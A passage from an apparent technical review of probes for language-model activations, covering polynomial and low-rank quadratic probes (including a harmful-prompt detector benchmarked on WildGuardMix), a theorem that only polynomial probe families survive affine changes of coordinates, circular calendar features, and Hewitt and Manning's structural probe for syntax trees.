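Low-rank probes have few parameters, but training does not always find the best ones. In the area experiment, Lee and Kondor's probe with one product explained 98.4% of the variance with 196 parameters. With 16 products, it explained 99.2% with 2,161 parameters, while the full quadratic probe explained 100% with slightly fewer, 2,145. A single product is already the right kind of function, so the 16-product probe's 0.8-point shortfall comes from training.

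### Truncated polynomial classifiers

Oldfield and colleagues use these terms to detect harmful prompts, in a probe they call a truncated polynomial classifier. They first train an ordinary logistic regression and fix its weights. They then add the quadratic term and train only its parameters, using the cross-entropy of the combined score. They add the higher-degree terms one at a time in the same way, up to degree five, so that each new term corrects the score from the earlier ones.

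As a result, the probe still works if the user stops after any degree. Training the whole polynomial at once instead made the shortened versions unreliable. To save computation, the probe can return an answer as soon as its estimated probability of harm is close enough to 0 or 1, and compute further terms only for uncertain cases. With suitable thresholds, this often matched the full polynomial while using only slightly more parameters per prompt than the linear probe.

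Term-by-term training also makes probe families easier to compare. The linear part is exactly the linear probe, so any change after adding the quadratic term comes from that term and its training. But the method may underestimate what a quadratic probe can do, because the best linear weights may change once quadratic terms are present.

The table shows test F1 in percent on WildGuardMix, averaged over five training runs. The polynomial has a CP rank of 64, and the two networks have about as many parameters as the polynomial. Each probe uses whichever of two layers did better on validation prompts.

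| Probe | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3-30B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.03 | 85.53 | 86.70 | 83.24 |
| Low-rank quadratic | 88.79 | 84.87 | 87.13 | 84.78 |
| One hidden layer | 88.49 | 85.48 | 87.86 | 83.77 |
| Four hidden layers | 88.39 | 85.24 | 87.31 | 83.84 |
| Polynomial of degree five | 88.86 | 85.57 | 88.05 | 84.48 |

The polynomial probe beats the linear probe by 0.04 to 1.35 points. These differences are small for a test set of about 1,700 prompts, on which an accuracy of 88% has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Comparing probes on the same prompts reduces that uncertainty, but averaging over training runs doesn't reduce the part that comes from the choice of test prompts.

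The low-rank quadratic probe is the best of all the probes on Llama-3.2-3B and the worst on Qwen3-30B. It differs from the polynomial probe cut off at degree two. Its score is hᵀAᵀAh, and AᵀA has no negative eigenvalues, so it can flag a prompt whose activation extends far along some direction but not one whose activation stays close to the centre. It also appears to have no linear part, since the paper lists 344,129 parameters for it on Gemma, only 65 more than the entries of A, and a linear part would need 5,376. So although it does worse than the linear probe on Qwen3-30B, this does not show that adding quadratic terms to a linear probe does harm.

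The validation scores suggest another reason for that loss. The validation prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts. On Qwen3-30B, the low-rank quadratic probe beat the linear one by 1.33 points in validation but lost by 0.66 on the test set, and the polynomial's lead shrank from 1.85 points in validation to 0.04 on the test set. The richer probes had evidently learned patterns in the training collection that were little help on the test prompts. On Gemma and gpt-oss, though, the polynomial's lead was larger on the test set than in validation.

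The choice of layer matters as much as the choice of probe. On Llama-3.2-3B, most of the apparent benefit of the higher-degree terms disappears when the linear probe uses a better layer. In a wider search, Oldfield and colleagues found that both the linear probe and the polynomial had their best validation scores at layer 12, which was not in the main comparison. At that layer, the polynomial leads by only 0.16 points on the test set, compared with 1.24 in the table, and the linear probe's score of 84.62 is higher than the polynomial's at layer 16.

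The strongest evidence for the polynomial probe comes from datasets it was not trained on. Linear and polynomial probes were trained on WildGuardMix, using layer 40 of Gemma, and tested on ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts of which about 7% are toxic. The polynomial probe reached an F1 of 57.7, compared with 46.3 for the linear probe, and wrongly flagged 8.0% of harmless prompts, down from 12.5%. Recall also rose, from 78.7% to 82.2%, so the polynomial probe did not reduce false positives merely by flagging fewer prompts. Overfitting to the training data would not explain this improvement.

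Oldfield and colleagues also varied the polynomial's CP rank and degree. Results were similar for ranks from 32 to 256, but a rank of one did not reliably improve on the linear probe. Gains levelled off as the degree rose towards ten, and adding a term sometimes lowered F1. If harmfulness depended on a single interaction between two features, a CP rank of one or two should have captured most of the gain.

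### Attributing a score to pairs of coordinates

A linear probe's score splits into one contribution wᵢhᵢ per coordinate. The quadratic term splits in the same way into contributions from pairs. For two different coordinates i and j, the contribution is

(Qᵢⱼ + Qⱼᵢ)hᵢhⱼ = 2(λ₁u₁ᵢu₁ⱼ + … + λ_Ru_Rᵢu_Rⱼ)hᵢhⱼ,

where uᵣᵢ is the i-th coordinate of uᵣ. This is an exact breakdown of the probe's score, which a network with ReLU units does not offer in such a direct form.

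Oldfield and colleagues give the example of a prompt asking for instructions to build a nuclear bomb. After the quadratic term, the probe's score is 18.11, where anything above zero means "harmful". Among the pairs with the largest contributions are coordinate 4830 with coordinate 2483 and coordinate 4830 with coordinate 4916, each of which adds 0.005. An activation of length 5,376 has about 14.4 million such pairs, so even these explain almost nothing on their own. The researchers acknowledge that the combinations are dense and "lack obvious legibility to humans". They suggest using features from a sparse autoencoder instead of raw coordinates, or forcing the probe to use only a few interactions. (A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a large set.)

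Eigenvectors give a much shorter breakdown, with at most 64 terms when the CP rank is 64. Unlike the directions u or those in a factored linear probe, they are also unique up to sign if the nonzero eigenvalues all differ. Researchers still have to work out what each eigenvector means.

### Full quadratic probes on real labels

Lee and Kondor tested how far full quadratic probes scale by predicting whether a word is singular or plural from the activations of three models in Pythia, a family of small language models. The table gives balanced accuracies. The reduced quadratic probe uses only the 64 directions of greatest variance.

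| Activation length | Linear | Full quadratic | Quadratic on 64 directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.919 | 0.917 | 0.900 |
| 768 | 0.926 | not feasible | 0.912 |
| 1,024 | 0.929 | not feasible | 0.855 |

At length 512, the full quadratic probe took 44 minutes to train, compared with 38 seconds for the linear probe, and was slightly less accurate. Since it can represent every linear probe, its lower accuracy must come from imperfect training or overfitting. The reduced probe was even less accurate because it had lost directions that carry grammatical number.

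"Not feasible" overstates what the test shows about the limits of quadratic probes. For an activation of length 768, a full quadratic probe has 296,065 parameters, far fewer than the 1.38 million in Oldfield and colleagues' polynomial for Gemma. Lee and Kondor fitted their classifiers with a standard logistic regression routine, which needs every product of coordinates as a separate input. Training Q by gradient descent avoids storing those products. The number of labelled examples then limits the probe more than computing time does.

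Nobody would expect a product to help with grammatical number either. Lee and Kondor found small gains on combined properties, such as whether a word is a noun, singular and the subject of its sentence. They first trained 30 linear probes for simple grammatical properties and then fitted polynomials to the probes' scores. Raising the degree from one to two increased AUROC by 0.2 to 2.0 points, and degree three added at most 0.1. With clean binary features, a linear probe could solve these tasks by checking whether the sum of the three features exceeds a threshold. The gains therefore reflect imperfect scores for the individual features rather than a combination that a linear probe cannot represent.

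### Whether networks contain quadratic structure

Quadratic probes would be more useful if networks arranged concepts in shapes that linear probes cannot describe. The best-known candidates are circles. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped similar sparse autoencoder directions in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B and found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in order around circles. They call a feature with several dimensions irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that vary independently or are never active together. The circle of days came closer to meeting this definition than typical groups of directions. Experiments that altered the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that these models use them for calendar arithmetic.

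A linear probe can be enough even when a feature is represented as a circle. Engels and colleagues describe their circles as linear in the sense that each lies in a low-dimensional subspace. Two linear scores give a day's position in the plane, and a straight line can separate any run of neighbouring days, such as the weekend, from the rest. Within the plane, linear probes fail on labels that alternate around the circle, and quadratic probes also fail when there are more alternations. Lee and Kondor placed 2N points on a circle with alternating labels, for N from 2 to 8. Polynomials of degree N classified new points almost perfectly, while those of degree N − 1 did no better than chance. Whether a month has 31 days changes ten times over the year, so a probe restricted to the circle of months would need degree five. A linear probe on the full activation could still succeed by using differences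 between the months outside that plane.

Calendar arithmetic involves products. If an activation represents a day as angle α and a number of days to add as angle β, the new day is at angle α + β, and cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β. A quadratic probe could read the answer from such an activation before the network had computed it.

Engels and colleagues also report that the circle of days represents time continuously, with times of day falling between the days. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They moved the activation for a day around the circle in equal steps at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Activations at later layers changed little near the seven days and quickly between them. Mentioning a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Moving the activation around the circle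 barely affected the hour the model predicted. In natural text, the activations formed seven clusters with empty space between them. A linear probe with one score per day is a natural choice for seven separate clusters.

The distance from the centre is a better candidate for a quadratic probe. Gupta and colleagues found that when a text leaves the day uncertain, the activation varies mainly along a line between the centre and a day, not around the circle. Within this plane, detecting uncertainty regardless of the day is the ring task from earlier in this section, so a probe would need the squared distance from the centre.

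Researchers have also looked for quadratic structure without choosing a property in advance. In *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, Dooms and Gauderis (2025) train an autoencoder whose features are products of two linear scores of the same activation x. It rebuilds the matrix xxᵀ, which contains all products of pairs of coordinates, rather than x itself. Any weighted sum of the features is a quadratic form, so the eigenvectors of that form show which directions the features use together. They grouped features that interact, projected activations onto the three main directions of each group and plotted the results. One plot shows an off-centre circle for the first digits of years, and another shows a triangle for different uses of the word "new". In the follow-up, *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026), a single feature can combine several products.

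Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 groups. Most concepts looked linear, but roughly half of the groups showed some additional nonlinear structure. They judged this by eye while looking for curved shapes, so it is only a rough estimate of how common such shapes are. It also doesn't show whether the network uses the curvature, or whether a quadratic probe for any particular property would beat a linear one.

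### What a quadratic probe's success or failure implies

Lee and Kondor ran an experiment in which the required polynomial degree was known in advance. They gave two Pythia models sentences of the form "A is true. B is false. C is true." and trained a linear probe for the truth of each statement. These probes were perfect at all the layers tested. They then fitted polynomials in the three probe scores. Predicting whether exactly one of A and B is true took degree two at every layer, and predicting whether an odd number of the three is true took degree three.

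As in the equality task, the quadratic fit's success on A and B does not show that the network compared the two statements. Fitting polynomials to linear scores is also a useful check on any quadratic probe whose eigenvectors seem to combine known features. If a quadratic function of a few linear scores does as well as the quadratic probe on the full activation, the activation need only contain those features separately to explain the result. If it does worse, the full-activation probe is using something else, which may be an unnamed feature, a difference in spread or a quirk of the dataset.

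On the three-statement task, degree-two polynomials reached an AUROC of at most 0.68, although the activations contained everything needed for a perfect answer. A quadratic probe can therefore fail even when the information is present. If the linear and quadratic probes have the same score and it is far from perfect, the property may depend on products of three or more features, or there may be too little data to find the right pairs. When both score close to the maximum, as on grammatical number, the linear probe is the better description because it achieves the same result with far fewer coefficients.

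## Which probe families survive a change of coordinates

A researcher can extend a linear probe by adding products of coordinates, either all of them up to some degree or a hand-picked few, or other functions such as exponentials and absolute values. Lee and Kondor propose that the choice of probe family should not depend on which coordinates a network happens to use, because two networks can behave identically while storing the same information in different coordinates. They prove that polynomials up to some degree are the only families that meet this criterion and are also simple in a specific sense.

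### Equal outputs and the final readout

A language model computes one score per vocabulary token, called a logit, by multiplying its last activation h by a readout matrix Λ. Some models also add a bias to each logit. Suppose a second model, with activations h* and readout Λ*, produces the same logits for every input, so that Λ*h* = Λh. Lee and Kondor show that h* = Gh for a single invertible matrix G if the first model's activations span all d dimensions and both readout matrices have rank d.

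The proof uses d tokens whose rows in Λ are linearly independent. The rows for the same tokens in Λ* are also independent. If a nontrivial combination of them were zero, the same combination of rows in Λ would give zero on every activation, which is impossible when the activations span the space. Keeping only these rows leaves two invertible d × d matrices, Λ_d and Λ*_d, with Λ*_d h* = Λ_d h. Solving for h* gives h* = Gh, with G = (Λ*_d)⁻¹Λ_d.

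These nondegeneracy conditions rule out differences between the models that would not affect their outputs. If Λ had a lower rank, some direction in activation space would affect no logit, and each model's activations could take any value along it. If the activations spanned only a subspace, the outputs would not determine G outside it. Both models must also have the same activation dimension, although the thought experiment behind the theorem lets their architectures differ arbitrarily.

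Softmax and biases change the result slightly. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so for models with equal probabilities the proof uses differences between logits, and the differences between readout rows must span all d dimensions. Biases also allow the activations to shift. If h* = h + b, subtracting Λb from the second model's biases keeps every logit the same. The general relation is therefore an affine map, h* = Gh + b.

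*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) had already proved the linear part of this result under a similar "diversity condition", and *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) restates it for models that assign equal likelihoods to every output.

Separately trained models never agree exactly, so Lee and Kondor add an approximate version. If the logit vectors of two models differ by at most ε in root mean square, some linear map brings their activations to within ε/σ of each other, where σ is the smallest singular value of the second readout matrix. A small ε is a much stronger requirement than close probabilities. If one token has a logit of 0 and nearly all the probability, lowering another token's logit from −20 to −40 changes that token's probability by only about two in a billion.

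### Closure under affine maps

Suppose a probe f reads a property from h, and another model stores h′ = g(h), where g is an invertible affine map. The probe f′(h′) = f(g⁻¹(h′)) gives every input the same score as f. A family is closed under affine maps if it contains f′ whenever it contains f. Linear probes are closed because replacing h by Ah + b in wᵀh + c gives another weighted sum plus a constant. If a family is not closed, its probes can fail to read a property in one model that they can read in the other, even though both models hold the same information.

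A family restricted to a few products has this problem. Suppose the activations have two coordinates, x and y, each +1 or −1, and a probe may use x, y, a constant and the single product xy. The probe solves the equality task using xy. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees gives the new coordinates x′ = (x − y)/√2 and y′ = (x + y)/√2.

| x | y | Target xy | x′ | y′ | x′y′ | ½(y′² − x′²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
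| +1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | √2 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | −√2 | 0 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | √2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −√2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

In the new coordinates the permitted product is zero at all four points, so the probe becomes a linear probe, which cannot solve the task. A full quadratic probe can still solve it by using the squares, as the last column shows. A probe of CP rank one in Lee and Kondor's sense, which is a product of two linear scores, can also solve it, because xy = ½(y′ + x′)(y′ − x′). Lee and Kondor prove in general that an invertible linear map preserves a limit on CP rank but not a limit on the number of coordinate products.

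### Why only polynomials remain

Closure alone does not keep a probe simple, since the set of all continuous functions is also closed. Lee and Kondor therefore also require the family to be a finite-dimensional linear space, meaning that it consists of all weighted sums of a finite set of basis functions. They prove that every family of continuous scores that meets both requirements consists of all polynomials up to some degree ℓ, except for the family that contains only the zero function. Linear probes are the case ℓ = 1 and full quadratic probes the case ℓ = 2.

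Lee and Kondor first show that every function in the family is smooth. If the family contains f(x), it also contains the shifted function f(x + a), and therefore the difference quotient (f(x + a) − f(x))/a. A finite-dimensional space contains its limits, so the family also contains the derivative of f. Only finitely many of the successive derivatives can be linearly independent, so f satisfies a linear differential equation with constant coefficients. In one dimension, the solutions are sums of polynomials multiplied by exponentials, including the complex exponentials that produce sines and cosines.

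Scaling then rules out the exponentials. A closed family that contained eˣ would also contain e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on. These functions are linearly independent, so the family would be infinite-dimensional.

A family that contains one quadratic term, such as x², also contains every other polynomial of degree two or less. Mixing the coordinates can turn x² into y² or (x + y)², and subtracting x² and y² from (x + y)² leaves 2xy. Differentiating x² gives 2x, and differentiating again gives a constant.

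Lee and Kondor present the link to probes as their contribution and cite earlier work for the mathematics. *On Loewner's characterization of polynomials* (Almira, 2016) gives a new proof of Loewner's 1959 theorem that, in two or more dimensions, closure under shifts, rotations and reflections is already enough to force a family to consist of polynomials. It is not enough in one dimension, where the sums of multiples of 2ˣ and 2⁻ˣ also form a closed family. *Characterization of polynomials by their invariance properties* (Almira and Hu, 2025) extends the result to other groups of maps, including shifts combined with a separate rescaling of each coordinate.

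Closure under these smaller groups implies that the scores are polynomials, but the family need not contain every polynomial of a given degree. For example, the scores α‖h‖² + wᵀh + c form a family that is closed under shifts, rotations and reflections. This family has only 4,098 coefficients at d = 4096, and it solves the ring task in two dimensions. The family in the worked example, with terms x, y, xy and a constant, is closed under shifts and separate rescaling of x and y. The case for the full quadratic family therefore depends on treating every invertible linear map as a symmetry, including maps that stretch some directions and mix others.

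### Tests on synthetic activations

Lee and Kondor first checked that each additional degree makes new tasks solvable. The full quadratic probe kept its perfect accuracy on the equality task after an affine change of coordinates. On the circle with 2N alternating labels, polynomials of degree N are sufficient, but those of degree N − 1 could not fit even the training points.

A polynomial of degree N − 1 fails on the circle because the labels change 2N times, but the polynomial crosses zero there at most 2(N − 1) times unless it is zero everywhere on the circle. The function cos(Nθ) has degree N in the coordinates and changes sign 2N times. These counts would be the same even if networks had no affine symmetry, so the tests are not evidence for or against closure as the right criterion.

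In their experiment with true and false statements, Lee and Kondor also tested "A and B", "all three" and "at least two of three". A degree-one polynomial was enough for each of these at every layer. Because the lowest sufficient degree for a task never varied between layers, they conclude that it depends on the task, not the layer. But the polynomials received only the three linear truth scores, not the full activation, so a layer that already stored "exactly one of A and B" along its own direction would have given much the same result.

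Lee and Kondor generated 64-dimensional activations and a target equal to the product of two linear scores plus a linear term and noise. They fitted a full quadratic probe and a sparse one limited to the 50 terms most correlated with the target, then applied 20 random affine maps to the activations without retraining. After they rewrote the full probe's coefficients for the new coordinates, its predictions matched the old ones to within 1.14 × 10⁻¹¹. The sparse probe, still restricted to the same 50 coefficient positions, had an R² of −18.3, so its squared error was about 19 times the variance of the target.

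The contrast is less informative than it looks, because the first result is an algebraic identity, up to rounding error, and a full quadratic probe would generally fail too if its coefficients were left unchanged. The sparse probe's score can also be written exactly in the new coordinates, but only with far more than 50 terms. The test therefore illustrates that sparsity depends on coordinates, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy a sparse probe would lose if it were retrained with newly chosen terms.

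In the area experiment, Lee and Kondor moved probes between four affinely related copies of the activations. Linear, full quadratic and low-rank quadratic probes kept their accuracy, while a sparse quadratic probe and a polynomial kernel probe fell to a negative R². A standard polynomial kernel such as (xᵀy + 1)² generates exactly the full quadratic family, so every function it learns has an equivalent in the new coordinates. Lee and Kondor attribute the kernel probe's failure to its features, but it must come from how they moved the probe.

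### Training and weight decay

If a probe family is closed under a change of coordinates, an equivalent probe exists in the new coordinates, but training may not find it. Lee and Kondor tested this on Pythia-70m. They reduced each activation to 29 numbers that capture the information 30 linear grammatical probes use, applied 20 random affine maps and retrained every probe after each map. The table gives results for five targets that combine grammatical properties. The second column follows from the probes' formulas.

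| Probe | Closed under affine maps? | Mean AUROC | Standard deviation across maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Yes | 0.969 | 0.0008 |
| Quadratic, CP rank 1 | Yes | 0.985 | 0.0011 |
| Quadratic, CP rank 2 | Yes | 0.986 | 0.0027 |
| Quadratic, squares of coordinates only | No | 0.978 | 0.0030 |
| Full quadratic | Yes | 0.985 | 0.0040 |
| Multilayer perceptron of similar size | Yes | 0.848 | 0.1883 |

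Closure does not determine stability. The perceptron is by far the least stable probe although its family is closed, and the probe with only squares, whose family is not closed, is more stable than the full quadratic probe. Differences in training must account for much of this pattern.

Weight decay is one likely cause. If a change of coordinates makes one coordinate ten times larger, a weight ten times smaller gives the same score, and the penalty on that weight, which is proportional to its square, falls to a hundredth. The penalized probe then relies more on that coordinate. Lee and Kondor's logistic regressions use such a penalty. For linear probes, a researcher can avoid the problem by first whitening the activations, which means centring and rescaling them so that all directions have equal variance and no correlation. After whitening, two affinely related sets of activations differ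 only by a rotation or reflection, which leaves the penalty unchanged.

Whitening does not always make a quadratic probe independent of the coordinates. In the worked example, a coefficient of 1 on xy has a squared penalty of 1. After the rotation, the same score has coefficients of ½ and −½, and its squared penalty is ½. Removing the penalty does not help when a probe has more coefficients than training examples. Many probes then fit the labels perfectly, and which one training produces can depend on the coordinates.

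### Closed families outside the theorem

No published response to the theorem seems to have appeared yet, but its definitions are enough to test its premises. Polynomials are not the only closed families with a fixed number of parameters. In a probe with one hidden layer, replacing h by Ah + b gives

vᵀg(U(Ah + b) + e) + c = vᵀg((UA)h + (Ub + e)) + c,

which is a probe of the same width with different input weights and offsets. The same holds for an RBF kernel with a learned linear map B, which compares two activations through exp(−‖Bx − By‖²/2σ²). An affine change of x and y replaces B by BA, and the shift cancels. (With a fixed B, the family is not closed, because A changes the distances.)

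The theorem does not cover these families because they are not linear spaces. The sum of two probes with 64 hidden units generally needs 128. Quadratic probes with a fixed CP rank do not form a linear space either, since the sum of two rank-one probes can have rank two. Taken literally, the theorem therefore excludes the low-rank probes that Lee and Kondor recommend.

Low-rank quadratic probes all lie inside the full quadratic family, which has finite dimension, whereas sums of hidden-layer probes generate an infinite-dimensional space. The theorem implies that any closed family whose sums generate a finite-dimensional space consists of polynomials. This version of the theorem allows low-rank quadratic probes and still rules out hidden-layer probes.

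The reply works only if dimension is a good measure of simplicity. At d = 4096, the dimension of the full quadratic family is about 32 times the parameter count of a probe with 64 hidden units. The theorem also sets no limit on the degree, and polynomials of high enough degree can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region.

### Layers without affine symmetry

The symmetry is proved only for the final readout, and it does not include shifts of the activations if the model has no readout biases. In that case, pure quadratic scores hᵀQh would be acceptable, because they are closed under invertible linear maps, though not under shifts.

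Lee and Kondor acknowledge that earlier layers may have other symmetries, but most of their language-model experiments use middle layers. Suppose one network holds a number u at a middle layer, while another holds u³ and takes the cube root later. The two networks produce the same outputs, but no affine map converts one activation to the other. A linear probe can read u from the first network, but no polynomial of any degree can read it exactly from the second over a whole range of values.

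Other layers allow fewer changes of coordinates than the theorem assumes. If a network applies ReLU to each hidden unit separately, reordering the units or multiplying one by a positive number leaves the output unchanged as long as the next layer's weights compensate, but mixing two units generally changes it. The individual coordinates are therefore part of how the network computes, and a probe restricted to a few products of them does not depend on an arbitrary choice of basis.

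## The structural probe: syntax as distance between tokens

Grammar concerns relations between words, so a probe for it has to compare activations. Hewitt and Manning (2019) introduced the structural probe in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* to test whether the distances between word activations in ELMo and BERT, after a linear map, match the distances between those words in the sentence's syntax tree.

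### From trees to distances

A dependency tree links every word in a sentence except the root to its grammatical parent. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. The blog post *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes* gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food", where "was" is one link from "chef" but four links from "store", the word immediately before it. The distances determine which words are linked, because the linked pairs are exactly the pairs at distance one.

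The probe consists of a k × d matrix B. For the activations x and y of two words in a sentence, it predicts a tree distance of ‖Bx − By‖². Training minimizes

Σ_s (1/n_s²) Σᵢⱼ |Tᵢⱼ − ‖Bhᵢ − Bhⱼ‖²|,

where s runs over the training sentences, n_s is the number of words in sentence s, and Tᵢⱼ is the tree distance between words i and j. If two words are four links apart and the probe predicts 3.2, the pair contributes 0.8 before the division by n_s². That division stops long sentences from dominating the loss through their many pairs.

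To recover a tree, Hewitt and Manning compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total predicted distance. Prim's algorithm finds it by starting from one word and repeatedly adding the shortest link between a word in the tree and a word outside it.

A second version of the probe predicts a word's depth, which is the number of links between the word and the root. The predicted depth is ‖Bh‖², where this version has its own matrix B. When two words are linked, the one with the smaller depth is the parent.

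The distance version is closed under affine maps, as is the RBF kernel with a learned matrix B. The depth version is a pure quadratic score, so it is closed under invertible linear maps but not under shifts.

### A quadratic score

Papers often call this probe linear, but only the map B is linear. Writing A = BᵀB gives

‖Bx − By‖² = (x − y)ᵀA(x − y) = xᵀAx + yᵀAy − 2xᵀAy.

The score is therefore a low-rank quadratic probe on the difference x − y. A has rank at most k and no negative eigenvalues, so predicted distances are never negative. Expanding the score gives one quadratic term for each word and a bilinear term for the pair.

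The probe can therefore solve a two-word version of the equality task. If x carries a feature a and y carries a feature b along the same direction, and each feature is +1 or −1, then a matrix B with a single row can compute (a − b)². This is 0 when the features are equal and 4 when they differ. The probe can therefore detect that two words agree even if the network has never compared them.

As with other factored matrices, training B instead of A enforces the rank limit at the cost of a convex loss.

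### Why squared distances fit trees

Hewitt and Manning found that squared distances worked better than ordinary ones but did not explain why. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) offers a geometric explanation. In a tree with a centre C and three leaves, such as a verb with three dependents, each leaf is at distance 1 from C and distance 2 from the other leaves.

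Ordinary Euclidean distances cannot reproduce these tree distances. If the first and second leaves are 2 apart and each is 1 from C, then C must be their midpoint. C must also be the midpoint of the first and third leaves. The second and third leaves are then at the same point, opposite the first leaf, although they should be 2 apart.

Squared distances fit the tree exactly. If C is at the origin and the leaves are at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the squared distance is 1 from C to each leaf and 1 + 1 = 2 between any two leaves.

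The same construction works for every tree. Coenen and colleagues place the root at the origin and each other word one unit from its parent, in a direction perpendicular to all the other steps, which takes n − 1 dimensions for a tree of n words. By the Pythagorean theorem, the squared distance between two words joined by a path of m links is m. A word's squared distance from the origin is therefore its depth, so in this ideal case a single matrix would work for both versions of the probe.

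No exponent below two works for every tree. With an exponent of 1.5, for example, the leaves of a star would have to be about 1.587 from each other and 1 from the centre. But among any five points at distance 1 from a centre, at least two are no more than √2.5 (about 1.581) apart, so the distances in a star with five leaves cannot be matched exactly.

Coenen and colleagues add that a network would not have to coordinate the directions of the steps, since random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. With random Gaussian steps in 1,024 dimensions, words four links apart have a mean squared distance of 4 with a standard deviation of about 0.18. (This value follows from the distribution in their proof, which the formula in their theorem does not match.)

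The construction shows that a network could store trees this way, but BERT's embeddings match it only roughly. In an exact embedding, every link would have a squared length of 1. Coenen and colleagues measured average squared lengths from about 1.2 to 2.5, depending on the grammatical relation.

### Scores on ELMo and BERT

Hewitt and Manning report two measures for the distance probe. One is the unlabelled undirected attachment score (UUAS), the percentage of links in the correct tree, ignoring punctuation, that the predicted tree also contains. A ten-word sentence has nine links, so a predicted tree with six of them scores 67%.

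The distance correlation (DSpr) covers distant words too. For each word, Hewitt and Manning compute the Spearman correlation between its true and predicted distances to the other words, which equals 1 when the two rankings are identical. They average these correlations across sentences of the same length, then average the results across lengths from 5 to 50 words. Squaring distances preserves their order, so it does not change either measure once the probe is trained.

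The table gives their results on the Penn Treebank. The last two columns show how often the depth probe gives the true root the smallest depth and how well its depth ranking correlates with the true ranking. The first four rows are baselines.

| Input to the probe | UUAS | Distance correlation | Root found (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain linking each word to the next | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
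| ELMo word vectors without context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Average of these vectors, weighted towards nearby words | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| These vectors after an untrained recurrent layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

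The chain scores 48.9 because nearly half of the links in these English sentences join neighbouring words. The most informative comparison is between ELMo's first layer and the untrained recurrent layer. Both produce activations of length 1,024 and are tested with the same probe, so the 17.2-point gap between them comes from what ELMo learned in training, not from the probe's capacity.

Hewitt and Manning obtained these scores with B allowed to be square, which gives it more than a million entries for an activation of length 1,024. They then limited its rank and found that UUAS stopped rising at a rank of 64 or 128 in all three models. Pal and Pawar (2024), in *Hitting "Probe"rty with Non-Linearity, and More*, found the same plateau for BERT on a different treebank. Hewitt and Manning call the similarity between models curious. The trees may partly explain it, because an exact embedding of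 the parse tree of a 65-word sentence needs 64 dimensions, whichever network supplies the activations.

The training objective also affects the scores. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compares the structural probe with a parser that has the same matrix B and distance function. Training adjusts the parser's distances so that their minimum spanning tree is the correct tree, but the distances don't have to equal the number of links between tokens. The parser had a higher UUAS in seven of nine languages, including English, where it led by 11.1 points, while the structural probe had the better distance correlation. Since both models can compute the same functions, the difference comes from the objective. The structural probe's UUAS therefore underestimates how many links a map of this kind can recover.

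### Adding direction and relation type

Distance is symmetric, so the distance probe cannot tell which of two linked words is the parent. It also cannot tell a subject from an object when both are one link from the verb. The depth probe supplies the direction but not the type of relation. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) point out in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* that five words can form only 125 undirected trees, but just over a billion trees when each link has a direction and one of 36 relation types.

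The vector v = Bx − By has a direction as well as a length. Swapping the two words turns v into −v, so its direction can indicate which word is the parent, and different relations can have different directions. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (2020) studies the transformed vectors as well as the distances between them. The polar probe in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) uses the length of v to indicate whether two words are linked, and its direction to indicate the type of relation and which word is the parent.

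### Orthogonal probes

Limisiewicz and Mareček (2020), in *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes*, rewrite the map so that researchers can see which directions it uses. Every matrix B has a singular value decomposition UDVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and D is diagonal. U cancels in the distance, leaving

‖Bx − By‖² = Σᵢ Dᵢᵢ²(vᵢᵀ(x − y))²,

where vᵢ is the i-th column of V. The probe rotates the activations with Vᵀ and then scales each coordinate. A penalty during training keeps V close to orthogonal.

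The orthogonal probe can compute the same functions as a structural probe with a square B, so any difference in scores comes from training. On BERT-large, the two had almost equal distance correlations, 0.842 for the orthogonal probe and 0.843 for the ordinary one. As a control, Limisiewicz and Mareček trained both on randomly generated trees. The correlation on the training sentences was then 0.220 for the orthogonal probe and 0.242 for the ordinary one, so the orthogonal probe memorized slightly less. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks do not suit distances because those tasks assign labels to word types, as White and colleagues note.

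Limisiewicz and Mareček also trained one rotation for several tasks, with separate scaling factors for each. One task was predicting distance in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, so that "dog" comes below "animal". At layer 16, syntactic distance used 126 directions and WordNet distance used 131, and they shared none. Training on distance and depth together also produces directed trees. A probe trained on all eight tasks at once still assigned the correct parent to 75.7% of words.

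### Hyperbolic probes

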